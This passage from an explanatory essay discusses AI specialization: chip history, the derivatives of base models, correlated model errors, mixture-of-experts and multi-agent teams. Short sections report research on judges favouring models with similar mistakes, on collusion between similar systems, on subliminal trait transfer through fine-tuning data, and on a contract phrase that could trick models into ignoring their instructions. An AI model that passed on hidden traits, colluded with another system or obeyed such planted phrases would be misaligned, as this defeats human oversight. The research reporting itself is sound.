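| Small, tuned on contracts | 1,667 | 833 | Half a report |

The two general models have the same opportunity cost, so giving one the contracts and the other the reports gains nothing. Only the tuned model has a comparative advantage in a field. In practice, tuning would also have to make the model better or cheaper at contracts, or nobody would pay for it.

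A small general model has a comparative advantage in easy requests, which is why routing those requests to it saves money. But law, medicine and accounting all have both easy and hard requests. This advantage therefore gives a customer reason to use two or three sizes of general model, but not a separate model for each profession.

Most of the evidence for savings concerns routing requests by difficulty, not to specialized models. FrugalGPT's cascade, RouteLLM's pairing of GPT-4 and Mixtral, and ChatGPT's router all used general models. NVIDIA's proposal is about specialized models, but its figures for how much work they could take over are estimates. A customer can also route requests by difficulty without using a second company or a specialized model. OpenAI, for example, sells both Luna and a mid-tier model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

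## What does the history of the general-purpose computer suggest?

Fast improvement helped general-purpose machines beat specialized ones once before, in computing. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a new chip maker, for a chip that would only run a calculator. Intel instead designed the 4004, a processor that could do any kind of computing, and programmed it to act as a calculator. Released in 1971, it was the first commercial microprocessor. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes the cycle that followed. Sales paid for better chips, which attracted new kinds of customers, whose purchases paid for the next improvement.

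As a result, a few firms made general machines and many firms wrote programs for them. A payroll program and a program for designing bridges have almost nothing in common, but both run on the same processor. If AI follows this pattern, a few companies will make the models, and specialization will survive in the applications.

### Four layers

Market power is a firm's ability to charge well above its costs without losing its customers. In AI it varies by layer.

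| Layer of AI | Rough equivalent in personal computers | Who has market power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors | NVIDIA, the leading designer, and the few firms that can manufacture advanced chips |
| Base models | Operating systems such as Windows | A handful of developers, though rivalry and price cuts limit what they can charge |
| Tuned models | Standard software that a consultant sets up for one industry | Hardly anyone, because tuning is cheap and customers can often do it themselves |
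| Applications | Payroll or design programs | Firms with data, trust or connections to other software that a rival cannot easily copy |

Companies have the most market power where fixed costs are highest. The number of companies able to make the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by about 2016. Thompson and Spanuth think this was probably because the cost of each new generation rose 13 percent a year while the market grew only 5 percent a year. The number of base-model developers could shrink in the same way if training costs start rising faster than their revenue.

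### How general chips overtook Lisp machines

In the 1970s, AI researchers liked to program in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Researchers at MIT had a prototype of a computer designed for Lisp by 1974, and in 1980 two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., set out to sell such machines. *Symbolics, Inc.*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, explains some of what made them fast. The hardware reserved 4 of every 32 bits to record what type of data the other 28 contained, and had special instructions for clearing out data that a program no longer needed.

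According to Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics had 58 percent of it. Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Its main machines cost between $36,000 and $125,000 that year. A general-purpose workstation from Sun started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for developers, and could also run a lot of other software. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

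Phillips explains why this tends to happen to makers of specialized chips. They charge a few customers a high price for a chip that does one thing very fast. Once a general-purpose chip is equally fast, most of those customers switch to it because it is much cheaper, and the specialized firm seldom has enough money to get ahead again. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, gives a similar account in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Workstation makers could buy ever faster and cheaper processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM, and Symbolics struggled to keep up. New software techniques also made Lisp run well on ordinary hardware.

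Symbolics had other problems. Graylin and colleagues mostly blame its management, which let engineers design their own monitors and shipped important products one or two years late. The company also signed long leases on offices it turned out not to need. But bad management at Symbolics cannot explain why Texas Instruments, a much larger company, stopped making Lisp machines in 1991. A drop in government funding and a backlash against AI hurt the whole industry and explain part of the decline. Even so, the machines probably could not have lasted much longer. By 1999, a general-purpose chip could imitate Symbolics's hardware in software and run its programs about as fast as Symbolics's own chips had.

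*The Hardware Lottery* (2020) notes that, besides Lisp machines, the few attempts in this era to build specialized supercomputers for research were also short-lived and financially unsustainable.

### When a specialized chip pays

Specialized chips returned when general ones began to improve more slowly. The performance per dollar of general processors rose 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Progress slowed partly because smaller transistors no longer allowed chips to run much faster.

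Thompson and Spanuth worked out when a buyer should choose a specialized chip. A specialized chip is faster at first but costs more, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the same money, the buyer could get a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip is worth buying if it does more work over the whole period than that series would. For that to happen, its lead has to last long enough, and enough people have to want it to spread the design cost.

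In symbols, the specialized chip pays if

S > ((1 + λ)ᵀ − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

where S is how many times faster it is at the start, λ is the yearly improvement in general chips, and T is the number of years of general chips that the same money would buy. The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over those years, compared with their speed at the start.

Suppose a specialized chip is ten times faster than a general one. The general chip costs $100, half for manufacturing and half for its share of the fixed costs, and the buyer replaces it every four years. The specialized chip also costs $50 to manufacture, but it has $30 million in fixed costs. If the company makes 167,000 of them, the fixed costs add about $180 per chip, bringing the price to $230. The same money would buy 2.3 general chips, or about 9.2 years of use.

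If general chips improve by 48 percent a year, they match the specialized chip after 5.9 years and are far ahead of it after 9.2. Their average speed over the 9.2 years is about ten times their starting speed, so the buyer does equally well with either. If the company sells fewer than 167,000 specialized chips, each one costs more and the general chips are the better choice.

If general chips improve by only 8 percent a year, they need 30 years to catch up with a specialized chip, and sales of 27,000 are enough to make the specialized chip worthwhile. The sales figure is less reliable, because at such low sales each chip is so expensive that the comparison covers about 46 years, longer than anyone keeps a chip. But slower progress clearly makes specialization easier to justify.

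The same reasoning explains why electric motors became specialized. Around 1917, when motors were still expensive, the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could power several appliances. Motors improved more slowly than processors later did, and today a blender and a hand-held fan contain very different motors. If motors had improved as quickly as processors, one design might have become standard.

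### What came back

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) shows both parts of the condition. In 2013 Google estimated that it would have to double its data-center capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed a chip that could only run neural networks, at a fixed cost that experts estimated to be tens of millions of dollars. Google said the performance gain equaled seven years of progress in ordinary chips. Few companies had enough work of one kind to justify such a fixed cost. *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer design, found that specialized chips had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets, such as video games and video playback on phones.

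The chips that came back are also less specialized than a Lisp machine. A TPU can run any neural network, whether it translates, recognizes faces or predicts the weather. The graphics processors that NVIDIA sells for AI can run an even wider range of programs. These chips made it possible to train today's general-purpose models, so specialized hardware has helped AI models become more general.

In phones, specialized circuits became parts of one device sold by one company rather than separate products. By 2018 the general processor took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and circuits for graphics, motion and neural networks took up much of the rest.

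### The condition applied to AI models

The next table shows how long a general product takes to match a specialized one that starts 2, 10 or 100 times better. For AI, "better" means cheaper for the same quality of work, and the rate of improvement is the roughly tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance.

| Rate at which the general product improves | 2 times better | 10 times better | 100 times better |
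|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year (processors, 2008–13) | 9 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| 48% a year (processors, 2000–04) | 1.8 years | 5.9 years | 11.7 years |
| Tenfold a year (AI models) | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

By this measure, AI models are improving much faster than processors did in the early 2000s, so a specialized model's lead should usually be short. A company that spends a year training its own model for accountants could lose a tenfold cost advantage before it has any customers.

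But the relevant rate is how fast general models improve at the specialist's own task. Language models have become much better at law and programming without becoming a substitute for a hurricane model. A specialized model can stay ahead for a long time at a task where general models are hardly improving, even if they are improving quickly at other tasks.

Tuned models also avoid part of the problem. Nobody can change a chip after manufacturing it, and designing a new one costs tens of millions of dollars. Tuning a model can cost thousands, and a developer can repeat it whenever a better base model comes out, so the tuned model benefits from general progress instead of competing against it. The developer still has to earn back the cost of each round of tuning before the next one. The condition therefore matters most for companies that train specialized models from scratch in fields where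 general models are improving quickly.

A slowdown in AI would change this, as it did for chips. If general models improved by only 48 percent a year, a tenfold advantage would last almost six years instead of one. Thompson and Spanuth warn that such a slowdown can cause further slowing, because customers who switch to specialized products stop paying for improvements to general ones. AI showed no sign of slowing down in late 2026, but chips also improved rapidly for decades before they hit physical limits.

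### Where the analogy fails

A processor does nothing without a program. Intel could not have done a customer's payroll by selling a better chip, so it needed software companies as much as they needed Intel. A general-purpose model, however, can do much of an application's job itself. A lawyer who might have bought contract-review software can instead give the contract to a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it.

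The model can also write the program. Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) describes a feature that lets people open "artifacts", including small programs Claude writes for them, as they would any other application on their computer. Customers may not need a software company for simple tools.

Companies that make models also sell applications, and in 2026 Anthropic expanded further into its own customers' markets. In June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new tools for particular industries threatened companies that build such tools on its models. In September, the company added tools for working together on documents and presentations, according to Nolan's *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office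 productivity tools* (2026) reports that by November Claude could join video calls as a visible participant.

Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it may compete with application companies "from time to time" in "select categories". European startups had long worried that the big model makers would take over their businesses.

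Personal computing had a similar conflict, but with Microsoft rather than the chip makers. Microsoft made Windows and also sold Word and Excel, which competed with other companies' programs for Windows. Many software companies survived, mostly in fields that Microsoft did not enter. An AI developer can enter more fields than Microsoft could, because the model it already sells can do some of the work in nearly every field.

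A developer may still choose not to compete with the application companies that use its model, because they pay for every request and it would lose that income if it drove them out of business. Besides a good model, selling to a hospital or a bank also requires a product that works with the customer's records and that the customer trusts. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reports that Anthropic's early efforts outside coding show promise but face steep challenges. None of these reports shows how much business application companies have lost.

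An application company that rents its model is in a weaker position than a software company was with Intel, because its supplier can raise the price, sell the same ability to a rival, or become a rival itself. The company can protect itself by designing its product to work with several base models, but only as long as several developers compete to supply them.

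## Are models derived from the same base model really distinct?

A company that does not want to depend on a rented model can download one and tune it to make its own. Developers have made hundreds of thousands of public models this way. These could count as many AI systems or as many versions of a few, depending on how much the tuning changes and whether the resulting models behave differently.

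### How developers make a derivative

In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on new examples, and every weight can change. In a short run, most weights move only slightly because they start at values that already work well.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. A neural network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W:

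W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 percent as many. The product BA can still change every number in W, but only in a pattern that 65,536 numbers can describe.

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when someone replaces it. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory. This produces a new file with different numbers, but the model is meant to behave the same.

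| Method | Weights the developer trains in a 7-billion-parameter model | Size of each derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All 7 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| LoRA, at the rate above | About 27 million | 55 megabytes, plus the shared base |
| Quantization to 4 bits | None, but it rounds all of them | 3.5 gigabytes |
| Prompt | None | A few kilobytes, plus the shared base |

### Family trees

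Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models there, using developers' own records of which model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned, and only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations long.

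Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' listed languages, tasks, licenses and other labels. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike, on average, than either was to the parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite result, so developers seem to push models in similar directions, for example from many languages toward English alone. In Smith's account of specialization, by contrast, workers start out alike and become different. But the comparison covers only labels, and two models with the same labels can still have different skills.

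Most derived models are built on a few companies' models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted more than 113,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen models by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 count of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day.

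Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives (Fortune, 2026), probably because it uses a looser definition of a derivative. Qwen is also a family of more than 460 models, so two derivatives may come from different base models and have less in common than their shared name suggests.

Counting a base model's derivatives overstates the number of different specialists, because many derivatives exist to make the model easier to run, not to give it new skills. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models less than a year old.

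### A coding model and its unnamed base

Some derivatives change far more. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's executives then acknowledged they had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor co-founder said it was "a miss" not to have mentioned this from the start. Moonshot said Cursor used the model under an authorized commercial partnership.

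Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi as the base model and describes how Cursor trained it further. Cursor first continued Kimi's general training on a large collection of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. This stage updated all of the model's roughly one trillion parameters. According to Cursor, only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model went into the original Kimi.

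Composer 2 is a specialist with extensive new training, but its first users had no way to know which base model it was built on. A customer who asked Kimi to check code written by Composer might have thought the two models were unrelated. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch, so it may not need an outside base for much longer.

### When mistakes coincide

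Checking one model with another works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time, and a user goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they always err on the same questions, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the second and third models add nothing. If they succeed or fail together on a random half of the questions and independently on the rest, the vote is wrong 6.4 percent of the time.

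Questions with more than two options allow a closer comparison, because two models can be wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if models guessed | Same wrong answer, measured |
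|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Related models were sometimes almost identical. A text-only Llama model and a Llama model that also reads images gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. The figure was 99.9 percent for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

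On average, though, common origins made only a modest difference. Other things being equal, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on Helm. A shared architecture, or network design, raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face. Models can share a design without sharing weights, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of a common base. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they came from different companies.

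Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models' shared mistakes explain only part of the gap.

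### Similar mistakes across companies

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deliberately left out comparisons between models from the same developer. Their measure of similarity corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with four options, two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 81.3 percent of them. Both would be right on 81 percent, and they would choose the same wrong answer by chance on another 0.3 percent. κ is zero when two models are no more alike than chance predicts. If these two actually agree on 90 percent, κ is 0.46. The full version of κ also takes into account the probability each model gives to every option.

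Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it. The researchers left the cause open. Kim and colleagues also used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent, but Kim's team found the same pattern on Helm and in models' ratings of résumés.

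Models that make similar mistakes are also worse at grading each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, though the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges favored models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

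In another of their experiments, strong models learned more from weaker models' answers when the two made different mistakes. Ricardo's condition for trade applies here too, because a model can learn little from another with the same knowledge.

### Similar ideas

Models also respond similarly to requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar these were, with 1 meaning identical. Across 25 leading models, the average similarity between the answers of any two models was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers were almost as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of one of Alibaba's Qwen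 models (0.82).

Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for these scores because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than pairs with different ideas.

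Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. They think the published evidence doesn't establish a "hivemind", partly because Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people, and found that models' answers on creative tasks are much more alike.

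### Traits that pass through numbers

Models with a common base can also pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which didn't mention cats. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal.

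The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A likely explanation is that the obsession slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated outputs, in a way that depends on the base model's exact weights. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those changes, its weights move toward the teacher's, whereas a student with different starting weights learns the numbers without picking up the obsession.

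Researchers have found the effect in several OpenAI models, a Qwen model and one of Google's small Gemma models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA. If that is right, developers might avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning. Otherwise, a company that distills one Qwen derivative into another could transfer an unwanted trait even after removing every bad answer from the training data.

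### Shared defects and shared repairs

The studies of similarity measured mistakes and wording, not collusion, so they neither confirm nor refute Drexler's worry that similar systems collude more easily. But Goel and colleagues' results with judges show that oversight can fail without collusion, because a judge that shares another model's misconception will mark the wrong answer as correct.

Common ancestry also has advantages for safety. If researchers find a hidden flaw in a base model, they know where to look for it in thousands of derivatives, and a test that detects the flaw in one derivative will often work on the others. Unrelated models might each need a separate investigation. A company that hosts a base model and its derivatives can also correct them all itself.

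Repairs are much harder to spread among downloaded models. If Alibaba fixes a flaw in Qwen, copies already downloaded don't change. Each owner has to find out about the fix and repeat the tuning on the new version. Some may not know that the flaw affects them. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and even a prominent company may not name its base model, as Composer 2's launch showed. Shared ancestry therefore makes flaws easier to correct mainly when people know the ancestry and someone can update the derivatives.

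### What can differ without a new base

The tests described above gave every model the same information, but access to different information is one of the main ways AI systems differ in practice. Suppose three copies of one model check loan applications. One can see bank records, another tax returns and the third an employer's payroll. Each is wrong 10 percent of the time. On 4 percent of applications, a flaw in the base model misleads all three. The remaining errors come from gaps in each copy's own records and are independent. The majority is wrong about 5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the copies all made the same mistakes. Better records could reduce this, but never below 4 percent, because all three copies would still have the flaw.

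Tools have a similar effect. A copy that can run a program to check its arithmetic will avoid some errors that an identical copy without the program makes.

Identical models can work against each other if they have different owners and instructions. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a price, one copy tries to lower it and the other to raise it. Each side has a reason to look for errors in the other's offer. But the copies share the base model's weaknesses, so a phrase in a contract that tricks the base model into ignoring its instructions will probably work on both.

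Models derived from the same base model can still be distinct in the other three senses, by having different weights, owners or goals. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting doesn't, but owners and goals can differ with either method. Different weights, data or tools are enough for a division of labor. Independent checking requires more than that, and even a different base model helps but doesn't guarantee it, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

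A downloaded derivative gives its owner some independence, because Alibaba cannot take back a Qwen model that someone already has. But the owner still depends on Alibaba, or another developer that releases its weights, for a better base model to tune.

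## Is specialization moving inside single AI systems?

A company can divide work among specialists without training or buying a separate model for each job. Many large general-purpose models contain sub-networks that each handle part of the text, and many products run several copies of one model in different roles. Either way, the specialists belong to one system with one owner, who doesn't have to trade for their work.

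### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer changes the list of numbers that represents the token, and in an ordinary model it uses all of its parameters to do so. In a mixture of experts, most of a layer's parameters sit in separate sub-networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A typical layer works like this:

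1. A small network called the gate gives every expert a score for the token.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It converts the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert does its own calculation on the token's numbers.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's result by its weight and adds the results together.

In symbols, the output is

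y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the list of numbers for the token, Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, and gᵢ is that expert's weight. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer keeps two. Their weights are proportional to e² and e¹, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27. The next layer has its own gate and its own experts, and chooses again. Training adjusts the gates and the experts together, so nobody decides in advance what any expert is for.

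Kimi K2.5, the 2026 open-weight model that Cursor used as a base, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer routes a token to 8 of 384 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. This weakens the case for using separate specialized models to save computation, because a large general model can also avoid running most of the parameters that a task doesn't need. A small specialist still takes up much less memory.

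### What the experts specialize in

Early evidence suggested that the sub-networks called "experts" do not each specialize in a subject such as law or chemistry. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, found no obvious division by topic. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The clearer patterns concerned the form of the text, such as the spaces that indent computer code, which consistently went to the same experts. A later survey, *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), says Mixtral's experts specialize in language families and in code or ordinary language, which is more than Mixtral's developers reported.

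Later designs divided the work more clearly. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) used many smaller experts, plus shared ones for knowledge that most tokens need. Switching off the experts that the gate rated highest hurt this model more than it hurt a comparable older design, which suggests that its experts were less interchangeable. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model with 64 experts per layer, some of which handled far more code or scientific papers than chance would predict. Its developers suspected that Mixtral's experts had started as copies of one existing network, which would have limited how different they became.

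Some experts also specialize by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much weight the gates gave each expert on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56 percent of the experts got clearly more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The degree of specialization can depend on training settings, according to the survey. For example, developers often penalize a model during training if a few experts get most of the tokens, which can push a subject's tokens toward experts that would otherwise not handle them.

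A whole expert may be too large a unit to measure. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined the neurons, the small calculating units of a network, inside experts that handle several subjects. It picked out the neurons it could link to exactly one subject, then compared each subject's share of them in one expert with its share overall. If medicine accounts for 10 percent of these neurons overall but 30 percent in one expert, that expert's enrichment for medicine is 3. No expert can score above 1 for every subject, so an expert doesn't look specialized just because it has many of these neurons. Every subject had enriched experts in every layer tested.

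The result also depends on whether researchers measure an expert's input or its output. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) defines separate scores for the tokens the gate sends to an expert and the tokens the expert's output makes more likely. An expert could receive words from every subject and still mostly promote one kind of word. The Mixtral analysis covered only where tokens went, so it could have missed this kind of specialization.

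Experts have different weights but the same base model, owner and goals. Nobody could sell one of Kimi's experts as a service, because it does only part of a calculation and depends on the rest of the network for its input.

### One model as five doctors

A scaffold around the network can run one model several times with different instructions. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026, works this way. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as an orchestrator that uses a simulated panel of clinical experts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that a single language model plays all five members of the panel. *Top journal vindicates the "AI doctor"* (DoNews, 2026), a column in Chinese, reports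 the same about the *Science* version.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the current favorite |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little |
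| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent |

Hospitals divide medicine by field because no doctor can master all of it, but Nori and colleagues think the best language models combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth. MAI-DxO therefore divides diagnosis by step instead of by field, so none of its roles is a cardiologist or an oncologist.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with a short summary of a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model.

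| System | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the final diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel's gain in accuracy over o3 was not statistically significant, but the drop in cost was. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from better instructions. The lone model got only a brief prompt that mostly explained how to ask questions and order tests, while the roles contained advice on method that the researchers had developed with physicians. A fairer test would give all that advice to one instance of the model.

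Park (2026), in the Korean-language report *"Better than a doctor"*, gives the accuracy in the *Science* version as 83 percent, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could look things up and 22 percent for those who could not. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, so the study does not show how the panel compares with the human division of labor it imitates.

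DoNews describes a patient in the study who kept falling and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone suggested nerve problems and missed the cause. The panel took into account that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy. Nori and colleagues also found that the panel often changed its hypothesis where o3 alone seemed to keep its first one. But Dr. Challenger has the same weights as Dr. Hypothesis, so although it can catch a hasty conclusion, it probably can't suggest a disease that the model has not learned about.

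### When a team of agents beats one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the main experiments, all members of a team ran the same model, and teams had the same computing budget as single agents. The table shows the results for teams in which a coordinating agent divides the task, checks the members' work and combines it.

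| Tasks | Success, single agent | Success, team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

Teams that debated without a coordinator beat single agents by 9 percent on the web tasks and 6 percent on the office tasks. Every kind of team did at least 57 percent better than single agents on financial analysis and at least 39 percent worse on Minecraft planning. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent.

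Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read news about regulation while a second reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations, without waiting for one another. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on a grid and crafting the wall. When a team of agents divided this task, one looked up the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two contributed almost nothing, and their messages used up part of the budget.

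Coordination costs grow faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the average number of turns that n agents take:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Three agents take about 24 turns by this formula, six take 69, and ten take 157. With a fixed budget, more turns leave less computing for each one, and the researchers concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little to reason well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a higher number for building web applications, where tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents. Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, because total token use kept rising as the team grew, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the application.

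Without a shared budget limit, teams can use far more computing. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its 2025 multi-agent research system as finding that agents consume 15 times as many tokens. They don't give the baseline, so the figure is only a rough guide to the extra computing.

They also report that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose members worked without communicating. This figure estimates the extra work caused by mistakes, not the number of failed tasks. Failure rates differed much less, at 63 percent of tasks for those teams and 53 percent for single agents.

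Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. If that is right, teams will be worth using on fewer of today's tasks as models improve. But the threshold comes from only six sets of tasks, and the statistical support for it weakens when the analysis accounts for that. The tasks were also short, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A job that takes an agent several days may benefit more from being divided, because one agent can't consider all of it at once.

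Most of the benefit of these teams seems to come from agents working in parallel and checking each other's results. These gains differ from the ones Smith described. His nailers became faster through practice, but a deployed model's weights don't change as it works. The agents differ only in their instructions and in what they have read, and those differences disappear when someone clears their memory.

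### Teams of different models

Ricardo's reasoning suggests that a team should do better if its members have different strengths. In a small follow-up, Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on the web tasks. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member.

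In one exception, a weak Claude model coordinating strong ones scored 42 percent, while a team of only strong Claude models scored 32 percent. OpenAI's and Google's models did worse with a weak coordinator than in all-strong teams. But for all three companies' models, strong workers with a weak coordinator beat weak workers with a strong coordinator.

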